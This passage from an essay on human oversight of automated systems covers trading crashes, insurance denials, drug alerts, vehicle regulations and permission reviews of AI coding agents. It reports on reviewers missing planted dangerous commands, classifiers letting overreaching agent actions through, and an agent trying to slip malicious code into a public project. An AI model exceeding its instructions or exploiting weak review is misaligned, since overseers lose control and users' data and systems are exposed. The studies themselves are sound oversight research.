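How long people need to understand a fault depends on what information they can get. Knight's employees had less than an hour, but all the relevant code and records were inside their own company. Traders in the Flash Crash could not have found the cause because they had no access to other firms' records. The Patriot crew might have identified the Tornado in the minute they had if the battery's main communications equipment had arrived, and a better radio link would have helped them more than faster reactions.

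When no one can respond in the time available, as with the fast garage door, either a machine has to act or someone has to slow the system down.

### How pauses and rate limits lengthen the window

Pausing a system extends the time people have to intervene by the length of the pause, provided the harm stops during it. The Flash Crash pause added five seconds, which was enough for a trader to cancel an order but far too little to find out why prices were falling. People would need a pause of minutes or longer to diagnose the cause.

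A pause in a fast system also needs an automatic trigger, because if a person has to start it, the harm continues until they react. CME's safeguard reacted to the gap between prices and did not have to identify the cause.

Rate limits work differently, by slowing the build-up of harm. If a firm can tolerate a total harm H, and harm builds up at a rate r, then

intervention window = H / r.

Halving the rate at which a trading system builds up unwanted positions doubles the time people have to stop it before the total becomes intolerable. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. If the firm could have tolerated $100 million of them, it would have had about 40 seconds to stop the system. A limit that cut the rate to one-twentieth would have given it more than 13 minutes.

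A limit that tight might also have held up genuine orders on a busy day. An automatic stop at a fixed total avoids this. At the average rate, Knight's account would have passed its $2 million limit in less than a second, which is too fast for a person watching a screen to catch but easy for a program. US rules already required brokers to have automatic controls of this kind. The SEC also noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders entering the system with those leaving it. Such a control could have revealed that a few hundred orders were turning into millions.

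Exchanges can also give people more time to study what happened and respond by making the harm reversible. After the Flash Crash, CME Group supported uniform standards for cancelling or repricing trades that were clearly mistakes. The drawback is that traders cannot be sure at first which of their trades will stand.

A missile strike cannot be reversed, so any delay has to come before the attack. ARI's brief proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds would let an officer take in a simple scene. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still made the wrong decision, so a short delay will not help much if the officer has nothing to check the recommendation against.

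Hill and Gerras, of the US Army War College, object more generally to human approval in fast, AI-driven warfare. They argue that small delays add up, so later decisions rest on outdated information. The objection is serious when an enemy is moving quickly, but waiting can also improve the information. If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have corrected the computer's mistake.

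## Records of people reviewing more decisions than they have time for

Knight Capital's staff had a single fault to deal with and misdiagnosed it. Other overseers could judge any one case correctly but have too many of them. A doctor can read a patient's file before refusing an insurance claim, but cannot read 60,000 files in a month. The limit here is throughput, the number of decisions people can properly review in a given time. A team keeps up only if

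cases per hour × review time per case ≤ reviewer time available per hour.

If a company's AI programs take 10,000 actions an hour and a person needs 36 seconds to check each one, checking them all takes 100 hours of work every hour. The company would need 100 reviewers working without pause, or 120 if each rests for 10 minutes an hour. It would need even more if the actions come in bursts.

A company whose reviewers have too little time can hire more of them if it thinks the reviews are worth the wages, whereas no amount of money would let a person stop a 25-millisecond price crash.

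### Insurance denials at Cigna

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two US news organisations, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm picked out tests and treatments that did not match the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about 10 seconds. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month.

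At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. A later report by the same two organisations, reposted by the campaign group PNHP, says Cigna allowed its doctors four minutes to decide whether to approve a treatment in advance, and some complained this was too short to do a good job. At that pace, the denials would have taken 20,000 hours, the work of about 60 full-time doctors over the two months.

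Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Most of the claims were for a few hundred dollars, and a full review could cost as much. Cigna had paid many such claims without looking at the file, and when it began refusing them the same way, the cost of unreviewed mistakes moved from the company to its customers.

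Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The figures come from internal company records, and former Cigna doctors confirmed that they used the system for quick denials.

The 1.2-second figure shows that nobody weighed the individual cases, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Appeals are a poor measure of wrong denials because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who did, a doctor, got his $350 blood test paid for when an outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

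### Warnings that doctors override

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, hospital software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a clash with another medicine. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of warnings. Pharmacists and other experts checked samples of the overrides and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

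A high override rate is therefore a poor measure of how well doctors judge the warnings. In one intensive-care study, doctors overrode 93% of dose warnings, and the experts agreed with 88.8% of those decisions. In a study of outpatients with poor kidney function, doctors overrode 78.2% of warnings, but the experts agreed with only 29.4% of the decisions they sampled. If the samples were representative, doctors wrongly dismissed about 10% of all warnings in the first study and 55% in the second.

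The kidney study, *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, also gives some evidence that the number of warnings matters. Doctors who received 20 or fewer kidney warnings in three years overrode 70% of them, while those who received more overrode 90.5%. The doctors who overrode most often were right slightly less often than the rest, which makes fatigue or habit a more likely explanation than better knowledge of their patients.

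Doctors who often override warnings can still be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care doctors who dismissed drug-interaction warnings most often, and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. Some of the remaining overrides put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

### Permission requests from coding agents

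A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. It can ask the developer for permission before taking an action that might do damage. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

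Many users have stopped answering approval requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with these requests switched off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%.

Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code often check its actions less carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An action can do harm that never appears in the code, such as deleting data or exposing a password.

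The requests can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and counts weak user review as a factor in 105. Of those 105, 80 involved a user who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved a request that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits whatever the script contains.

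Anthropic points out that most requests are probably safe, so a 97% approval rate does not necessarily mean that developers are rubber-stamping them. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A developer who refuses 9 of those and 21 harmless ones approves 97% of the total, the same rate as a developer who refuses 1 dangerous request and 29 harmless ones.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that decides what OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may do outside its sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely. This reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests but refused 90.3% of the test cases in which OpenAI had made an agent overstep its instructions.

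Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. They evidently read the plans, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust. Testing whether reviewers are paying attention requires counting the bad requests they refuse.

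### How many bad requests people catch

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a study they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to block each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

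The testers stopped only 6 commands that the classifier would have allowed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default in its own product, and the testers' own projects were not at risk, so they may have been less motivated to catch dangerous commands. The company does not report how many harmless requests the testers refused, so we cannot tell whether testers who had seen many requests had become more reluctant to refuse or had stopped reading. But 13.6% is so low that people would still miss most of the dangerous commands even if motivation made a large difference.

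People did better in an experiment where reviewing was their only task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each. Half the requests were unsafe, often in a way that only earlier steps revealed. For example, an agent might ask to send a report to an approved auditor after filling it with data the user had said not to share. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

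| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference between the last two displays could be chance, but the gain from the extra information was large. That information also roughly doubled the time per decision, which would cut a reviewer's pace from about 220 decisions an hour to 110.

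With the short description, the volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The volunteers had no other work to do, and on average half the requests they saw were unsafe. The testers, whose situation was closer to a developer's, were busy coding and saw one unsafe request in a whole session. Baggage screeners and people supervising automation also miss more when targets are rare or other tasks compete for their attention.

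### Hiring, sampling, triage and batches

Hiring more reviewers keeps a check on every case, but the cost rises in proportion to the number of cases. Cigna's doctors would have needed 200 times as many hours to spend four minutes on each denial.

Sampling takes much less reviewer time. Five reviewers could check 500 of the 10,000 hourly actions in the earlier example. If 10 of the 10,000 were dangerous, the sample would have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including at least one, so sampling would prevent few of them. Over a 40-hour week, however, the reviewers would see about 20 dangerous actions, enough to estimate roughly how often they occur.

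Sampling works best where someone can correct mistakes afterwards. Cigna's doctors could have read 1,000 of the 300,000 files for four minutes each in 67 hours, less time than they spent signing the denials. The company could then have estimated the share of denials that were wrong to within about 3 percentage points and reopened the kinds of claim that went wrong most often. Many US states require a doctor to look at a case before an insurer denies a claim on medical grounds, and the other patients would still not have had that review.

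Triage sends people only the cases with the most at stake. OpenAI says its principle is to let low-risk actions run freely and stop higher-risk ones for review. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* runs approved or sandboxed actions at once and passes the rest to a classifier that can ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 Codex actions, all but 720 of which stayed inside the sandbox. The automatic reviewer denied 7 of the 720, and Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those, leaving 3 for the user. At 36 seconds each, reviewing all 10,000 actions would take people 100 hours. The sandbox alone reduces that to 7.2 hours, and adding the automatic reviewer reduces it to under 2 minutes.

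People never see the dangerous actions that the filter misses. Anthropic reported in an earlier post that its classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In these cases, the classifier usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. The programmer Simon Willison remarked of the later test that blocking 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through.

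A person can also approve a case that the filter has correctly flagged, so

share of bad cases stopped = share flagged × share of flagged cases refused.

If a filter flags 90% of bad actions and people refuse 60% of those, together they stop 54%.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested triage on people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated personal assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the 7 that overstepped. For another group, a model allowed 8 harmless actions and left the other 10 for participants to review, including all 7 that overstepped, of which they blocked 53.9%. Having fewer requests did not make this group stricter, although they spent about 12 seconds on each instead of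 8.

They may have wanted some of the actions they approved. Of those who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. But about a third also let it read private messages or bank transactions.

Approving decisions in batches saves the most time but discards the most information. Cigna's doctors signed 50 denials at once. Developers similarly approve many actions in advance when they write standing rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program. A third group in Yan's study wrote rules for whole categories of action, such as spending money, and blocked only 40% of overreaching actions. They mostly chose "ask me each time", then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

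Approving a plan is a more promising way to batch decisions, because one approval covers many steps and users do push back on plans. It gives no protection if the agent then departs from the plan.

### Whether reviewing AI agents has become a formality

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make effective oversight harder and that long use of them erodes the skills that oversight requires, much as Bainbridge said of plant operators. They want developers to design agents around overseers' needs. Agent developers also acknowledge that there can be too much to review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that the amount of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can check thoroughly. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, writes that approving every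 command becomes a bottleneck once agents run for hours or in parallel.

Anthropic defends selective review, in which people don't have to approve every action but must be able to intervene when it matters. It points out that experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, and new users in 5%. The interruptions show that experienced users are watching, but they don't show that those users would catch something dangerous. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%).

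Reviewing only irreversible actions could make the workload manageable. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones, which one person could check in 48 minutes at 36 seconds each. However, the estimate relies on Claude's classification of the actions, and a working system would have to recognise the irreversible ones before they ran.

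Selective review has worked in at least one reported case. In *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, Neely (2026) recounts a UK AI Security Institute report in which a human reviewer stopped an agent from slipping malicious code into a public software project.

For routine permission requests, the evidence favours Mitchell and colleagues, because people who catch only one dangerous command in seven provide very little protection. People clearly have time for selective review, but there is less evidence that they judge the selected cases well. Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that the model referred to them. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that showing reviewers the history behind a request would help. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It could test that advice by planting dangerous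 requests among the few that are referred to a person, as it did when people had many requests to review.

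## When a measured limit makes a duty impossible

No trader can stop a 25-millisecond price crash by hand. Someone might also say that people cannot spot an AI agent's dangerous requests, since 86% of Anthropic's testers failed to refuse one. After an accident, a supervisor could use either finding as an excuse, with the same argument:

1. A person has a duty to do something only if they can do it.
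2. Measurements show that supervisors cannot do this.
3. So supervisors have no duty to do it.

The conclusion follows only if "can" means the same in both premises. In *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, Vranas (2007) says a person can do something if they have both the ability and the opportunity. Ability covers skills, physical capacities and knowledge, and opportunity is a situation that allows the person to use them. A good chess player cannot beat someone who refuses to play, because they have no opportunity to. But a woman who cannot bring herself to reach into a cesspool for her wallet can still do it in Vranas's sense.

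Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, proposes a different test. A person can do something if they would tend to succeed if they tried and did not give up. The two definitions differ when success is unlikely. Vranas allows that a chess player may be able to beat an opponent who usually wins. Under Estlund's test, someone who might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack is not able to draw it.

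### Whether a duty requires the ability to fulfil it

Vranas defends the first premise in three steps. If a person has a duty to do something, they have a reason to do it. A person can have a reason to do only what is open to them. An action is open to a person only if they have the ability and opportunity to do it. Vranas admits that the second step may be more controversial than the principle it supports.

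Examples make the principle that "ought" implies "can" attractive. In *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, Bradley (2024) retells one from David Copp, in which sharks would attack Aurelia before she could reach a drowning man. That seems enough to show she is not required to rescue him. A supervisor is in much the same position when a machine does its damage before anyone can reach the switch.

Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) list Kant, Sidgwick, Moore and Parfit among the philosophers who accept the principle, and Peter Graham among the few who reject it. Graham's 2011 argument concerns when we may use force. Suppose a man with an irresistible compulsion is about to push a stranger in front of a train, and a bystander can stop him only by breaking his arm. Most people think the bystander may do it. Graham would say this is because the push would be wrong, even though the man cannot help it.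 A defender of the principle can reply that the danger to the stranger is enough to justify force, as it would be if the man were sleepwalking. The argument has little bearing on supervisors, who usually fail by not acting.

Other critics have surveyed the public. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) reports eight online experiments. In one, a lifeguard could reach either of two drowning swimmers but not both, and 93% of participants said she had a duty to rescue both and was physically unable to. In another, no human could have swum fast enough to save a drowning girl, yet 95% chose the answer that the only man nearby ought to save her but was not able to.

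These results may reflect the wording more than what people believe. Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, repeated the experiment about Walter, who promises to collect a friend from the airport and then has a serious car accident. With the original wording, 88% said he was obligated "but" not able. When the answer said he was obligated "even if" he was not able, only 5% chose it. In a second study, 23 of 31 people who had given the original answer said they did not mean that Walter was still obligated after the accident.

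Kurthy and colleagues also tested whether the phrase "even if" might have pushed people the other way. They described a playground safety worker who sees broken glass and is suddenly paralysed. About 86% of participants said he had no obligation to remove it, and the share was nearly the same when the answers did not mention his inability. Several of the 12 who disagreed said that removing glass was his job.

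Bradley quotes the philosopher Richard Feldman, who holds that teachers ought to explain things clearly even if they are too incompetent to do so. This minority view matters here because supervisors' duties, like teachers', also come from their jobs. Kurthy and colleagues suggest separating what a role normally requires from what a person is bound to do at a particular moment. Under that distinction, an operator's job description may include stopping the machine, even though the operator has no duty to stop it on a night when nobody could.

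The results on blame were similar in both sets of experiments. In one of Buckwalter and Turri's experiments, 97% of participants said that the injured Walter was unable to collect his friend and did not deserve blame. A supervisor who could not have prevented an accident therefore has an excuse even if the first premise is false.

Bradley argues that both sides are partly right because people use "ought" for different purposes. It implies "can" when they are deciding what to do or giving advice, but not when they are describing an ideal. "Nobody ought to be killed by an automated car" is true as an ideal even if no operator could prevent every death. Engineers can aim for this ideal, but it doesn't guide the operator's actions or justify blaming them.

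When a duty ends also matters. Vranas imagines someone who must return a rare book by 9 a.m. but has left it in a distant country. At 8:30 they get the chance to buy the only other copy, which the owner would like just as much. They now ought to buy and deliver it, but they clearly have no duty to deliver both copies, so the original duty must have ended before the deadline. New duties usually replace the old one. A supervisor who is too late to prevent a collision may still have to call an ambulance.

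In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, Chituc and colleagues (2016) found that most participants thought a man ought to keep a promise he was unable to keep only when the inability was his own fault. Bradley's account fits this finding because it allows us to blame people for failing to do something impossible if the impossibility is their fault.

### Four findings that people report as "cannot"

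The second premise causes more trouble, because researchers and journalists use "cannot" for at least four different findings.

| Finding | Example | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|
| No human could do it | Stopping a 25-millisecond price crash by hand | There is no such duty |
| This person could not do it in the state they were in | A fighter pilot who has passed out in a turn | No duty at that moment, though the pilot may have had earlier ones |
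| Anyone could do it each time, but nobody could do it every time | Catching all of 500 faults | A duty on each occasion, but no duty to have a perfect record |
| People can do it but usually do not | Reading a request before approving it | The duty remains |

An average response time cannot show that a task is impossible for everyone, because some people are faster than average. A claim that no human could respond within 3 seconds would need evidence about the fastest responses. This hardly matters for a price crash, because even the quickest person is far too slow to respond.

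What people can do also depends on their equipment. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the codes for one identification signal, so they could not check it, however skilled they were. Someone else may have had a duty to give them the codes. Vranas (2024), in *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, describes an accountant who has to make sure a company's tax return is filed by 5 p.m. but does not have to file it personally. A company can likewise have a duty to make sure a machine stops in time, even if no employee could stop it by hand.

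### The chance of a perfect record

Suppose an operator has a 1% chance of missing each fault and one miss does not make another more likely. The chance of catching all 500 faults is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7%.

On average, the operator will miss five of the 500 faults. To have a 90% chance of catching them all, the operator could miss no more than about one fault in 4,700.

If the misses come in clusters, a perfect record is more likely. For example, the 500 faults might be spread evenly over 100 shifts. On each shift, the operator might have a 1% chance of being too tired to notice any faults and otherwise catch them all. The operator would still miss 1% of faults on average, but the chance of a perfect record would rise to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

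If misses are independent, the operator has less than a 1% chance of catching every fault. By Estlund's test, nobody with that miss rate can do it. Vranas's definition is broader because it doesn't require an ability to make success likely, but an employer who demanded a perfect record would still almost never get one.

An operator may have a duty to catch each fault without having a duty to catch all 500. Inferring the second duty from the first seems natural, but it contradicts "ought implies can" if the operator cannot catch them all. The simplest way to avoid the contradiction is to reject that inference.

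Operators cannot catch every fault, but this limit does not excuse any particular miss. A lifeguard who can reach only one of two swimmers has an excuse for leaving the other, whereas catching 499 faults does not prevent an operator from catching the 500th. An investigator still has to find out what happened on that occasion, but should not treat one miss in 500 as proof of carelessness.

A perfect record can also remain an ideal. Estlund (2020) claims in *Precis of Utopophobia* that a standard of social justice can be correct even if no society will ever meet it. But Estlund also grants that what cannot be done is not required.

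### Unable or unwilling

Anthropic's testers could have read the dangerous command before approving it, and a driver looking at a phone can usually look at the road instead. Estlund's example is Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the roadside because he is too selfish to make himself dispose of it properly. Bill can dispose of it properly, because he would succeed if he tried and did not give up, so it would be silly to say he has no duty to.

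Estlund imagines a queue of people behind Bill who all make the same excuse. Each gets the same answer, even if the queue contains the whole human race. If he is right, a duty to read these requests holds even if nobody reads them. Nicholas Southwood argues that Estlund's objection to such excuses fails. Estlund also leaves aside addictions, phobias and compulsions, where the excuse is more plausible.

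Bill's case is also easy because putting out the rubbish takes little effort. A developer who had to study hundreds of requests a day could fairly complain that the duty was too demanding. Estlund accepts for the sake of argument that excessive demands can defeat a duty, but says the reason must be a moral one, such as the value of what the person would have to give up. He does not think it is enough that most people would fail to do what the duty requires.

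People's usual behavior matters much more in designing a system. Estlund calls an institutional proposal worthless if it ignores how people will actually behave. To reconcile this with the verdict on Bill, he borrows the case of Professor Procrastinate, who has a duty to accept a book review and write it. But the professor will never write the review if he accepts, so many philosophers think he ought to refuse. Likewise, the driver of a Level 2 car ought to watch the road, but a manufacturer that knows many drivers will not may be wrong to sell a car that is safe only if they do.

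### What one person could have done

Philosophers distinguish between general and specific ability. A pianist on a train with no piano has the general ability to play but not the specific ability to play at that moment. Whether a supervisor had a duty at a particular moment depends on specific ability, but most experiments measure how well a group performs in general.

Suppose 95% of drivers in a simulator brake within 4 seconds. Later, a driver on a real road has 4 seconds to brake, fails, and crashes. The simulator result has two possible explanations. Every driver may succeed 95% of the time, in which case the driver who crashed could normally have braked in time. Or 95% of drivers may always succeed while 5% are always too slow, in which case the driver who crashed must be one of the slow ones and has an excuse.

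Researchers would have to test each driver repeatedly to tell these groups apart. Real groups are probably somewhere in between, but differences between people can be large, as they were among the airport screeners.

Repeated tests would still not show how tired the driver was on the day. People also do not always perform as well as they can, since drivers take longer to act when they have more time. A success under similar conditions is better evidence of what a person could have done. If an operator caught one fault, they could probably have caught another of the same kind on the same screen ten minutes later.

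A regulator writing a rule for all drivers can directly use a percentile of their measured limits, because a rule that 5% of drivers can never follow is unfair to that 5%, whoever they are. If a court judging one driver relied on the same percentile, it might blame a driver who could not have done better or excuse one who could have.

### Lapses of attention

A driver whose mind wanders just as a car pulls out may have good eyesight and plenty of time to brake. It is hard to say whether such a driver was unable to respond or was able to but didn't.

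Murray and Vargas (2020), in *Vigilance and Control*, treat many lapses as failures to use an ability. In their main example, Randy promises a friend to buy bourbon on his way to work, but he starts thinking about a paper he is writing and passes the shop without stopping. Randy never decided to break his promise, but he was able to remember it, and because he had promised, it was reasonable to expect him to.

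They contrast him with Faye, who is short of money and walks past a shop where she would have won a large prize as the millionth customer. Faye is not to blame because she could not have known about the prize. An operator who daydreams through a familiar warning is like Randy, while one whose screen never showed the fault is like Faye.

Murray and Vargas argue that a lapse can be predictable without being an inability. Asking whether a dam can hold back a flood is asking for a prediction, but an author may be able to meet a deadline even if everyone expects them to miss it. Similarly, a psychologist may predict that a lookout will miss three signals in ten, although the lookout is able to detect any one of them.

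But Randy did not choose to forget, and some philosophers doubt that people deserve blame for omissions they neither chose nor noticed. *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions: A New Tracing View* belongs, as its subtitle indicates, to a tradition that traces blame back to something the person did earlier. This works well for the Tempe operator, who was streaming a television show, but less well for an operator who arrives rested, puts the phone away and loses focus anyway. Murray and Vargas could still hold that operator responsible, provided it was reasonable to expect the operator to stay attentive.

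Estlund's test depends on what would happen if the person tried and did not give up. It is hard to apply here because people whose attention drifts have stopped trying without realising it.

People who recover as quickly as Mackworth's volunteer did after a telephone call could probably detect signals all along. But reminding themselves to be alert did not help his other volunteers. After an hour on watch, a person may therefore still be able to detect a signal but be unable to restore their own attention without a break or a call from someone else. An employer who provides neither shares responsibility for missed signals.

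Murray and Vargas describe two cases where it is unreasonable to expect someone to stay attentive. In the first, the person has good reason to refuse the role, such as someone who is hopeless at navigating being asked to guide friends around a foreign city. In the second, something in the situation systematically undermines an ability the person normally has. A long watch without breaks could count as the second, because it makes most people perform worse.

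The vigilance decrement only partly excuses an operator who misses a signal. People still detect many signals late in a long watch, but lapses become more common, which is a reason to blame the operator less and to expect more of whoever planned the shift.

Murray and Vargas compare unwitting omissions to what Santiago Amaya and John Doris call performance mistakes, which are mistakes people make at things they can do competently. When LeBron James throws a bad pass, nobody concludes that he cannot play basketball. If someone keeps failing, Murray and Vargas think others should either blame that person or expect less of them. When nearly everyone fails under the same conditions, expecting less is usually better, because blaming each operator will not make the next one more attentive.

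### Questions to ask about a duty

Someone deciding whether a measured limit makes a duty impossible can ask:

1. Does the duty require a single response, a response every time, or only reasonable care? A limit may rule out a perfect record without excusing any particular miss.
2. Could a rested, trained and attentive person do it in the time available, with the information and controls provided? If not, the supervisor has no duty to do it, but someone else may have a duty to change the equipment or slow the machine.
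3. Could this person do it in the state they were in? If not, who was responsible for that state?
4. How likely is it that even a good supervisor would succeed on every occasion? If it is very unlikely, the system needs some way to cope with the misses.
5. Do people succeed when they get a reminder, a reward or a reason to care? If they do, they probably had the ability, and the remaining question is whether it was reasonable to expect them to use it unaided.
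6. Did the researchers measure the best that people can do, or what they usually do? Usual performance is a good guide to whether a system will be safe but a poor guide to whether one supervisor deserves blame.

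## Supervisory duties tested against the evidence

Few rules that require people to supervise machines state how much time the supervisor has to intervene, although that time largely determines whether anyone can comply. This section gives each of six common duties one of four verdicts. A duty is impossible if no rested, trained and attentive person could fulfil it in the time available. It is impossible to fulfil every time if people can succeed on any given occasion but will not succeed on all of them. It is hard if people can do it but often fail, and feasible if ordinary care is usually enough.

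### Watching the road without a lapse

Level 2 cars in many countries have to meet *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a vehicle standard agreed by governments through the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The regulation binds manufacturers, who have to build cars that check whether the driver is paying attention. According to its introduction, drivers "shall permanently monitor the environment and vehicle/system performance", but the regulation is not intended to set requirements for them.

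Above 10 km/h, the car must warn a driver who has looked away for 5 seconds and intensify the warning within another 3. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin to stop itself within 10 seconds of the stronger warning. A driver could therefore look away for 18 seconds before the car had to begin stopping. At 120 km/h, the car would travel 167 metres before the first warning and 600 metres over the full 18 seconds.

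The regulation sets no time window for the driver to intervene. The warning times allow hazards to go unseen for 5 seconds, whereas permanent monitoring would let a driver respond as soon as a hazard appeared. A driver can also count as attentive again after looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds. The Ford in the San Antonio crash used the same minimum for resetting its timer. Regulation 171 does require manufacturers to address repeated short glances away, for instance by requiring a longer look at the road before the timer resets.

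Driver-monitoring cameras can't detect every lapse in attention. According to the regulation's introduction, driver monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". Such monitoring would probably have classified most of the Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle as attentive.

No driver can always meet a duty to watch without lapse, and watching well enough to catch most hazards is hard. Suppose a million drivers each use a Level 2 system for 200 hours a year, and the system meets a hazard it cannot handle once every 1,000 hours. The drivers will face 200,000 such hazards a year. If they miss 1%, the manufacturer can expect 2,000 misses a year, even though each driver will miss only about one every 500 years.

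Regulators are both tightening and loosening these requirements. In July 2026 the EU began requiring a camera that watches the driver's face, according to *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars* (Popa, 2026). In the same week, the head of NHTSA questioned whether driverless cars need manual controls at all. The European road-safety group ETSC reports in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that UNECE delegates endorsed letting Level 2 cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, including hands-free on motorways. A later proposal would let cars withhold reminders to hold the wheel at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

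Holding the wheel had no visible benefit in the Volvo experiments, so dropping the reminder to hold it may matter less than it seems. Dropping the confirmation before overtaking is a bigger change, because the car no longer stays in its lane when the driver is daydreaming. It will overtake unless the driver notices and intervenes.

### Taking over when the car issues a request

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves on motorways at up to 130 km/h. If the driver ignores a takeover request, the car must start a manoeuvre to stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request begins. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* calls this 10-second period a "de facto international benchmark".

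The 10 seconds are a minimum wait before the car begins to stop, so they don't guarantee 10 seconds of clear road. When the end point of the automation is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car has to issue the request early enough to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at that rate, so it must issue the request at least 524 metres before the end point.

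When something unexpected happens, such as a load falling from a lorry, the car issues the request when it detects the problem, however little time is left. It must keep driving while the driver prepares to take over, and must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop immediately.

The earlier estimates for older drivers who were reading when the request came show the effect of the time budget. The table is again based on the assumption that these drivers need 4 seconds to complete a manoeuvre after they begin to act.

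| Time budget | Drivers who would start too late | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | All | Impossible |
| 10 s | 16%, or about 6% if they hurry | Feasible for most drivers, but impossible to fulfil every time |
| 30 s | About 2 in a million | Feasible for a driver who is awake and well |

The last figure comes only from extending a curve far beyond the data, and it leaves out drivers who are asleep or ill, who would probably account for nearly all failures with so much warning. Thirty seconds of warning is also hard to provide, because at 120 km/h the car would have to identify the problem a kilometre away. It can do that for an exit on its map but not for a load that has just fallen onto the road.

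Because some drivers will always fail to respond, the car's ability to stop by itself matters at least as much as the 10 seconds. Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If the car has not been able to confirm this over the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, then issue a takeover request if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds. A driver who nods off could therefore sleep for up to 45 seconds before the request. When the car issues a request, it must also switch off films and other entertainment on its own screens, but it cannot interrupt a driver who is reading a book.

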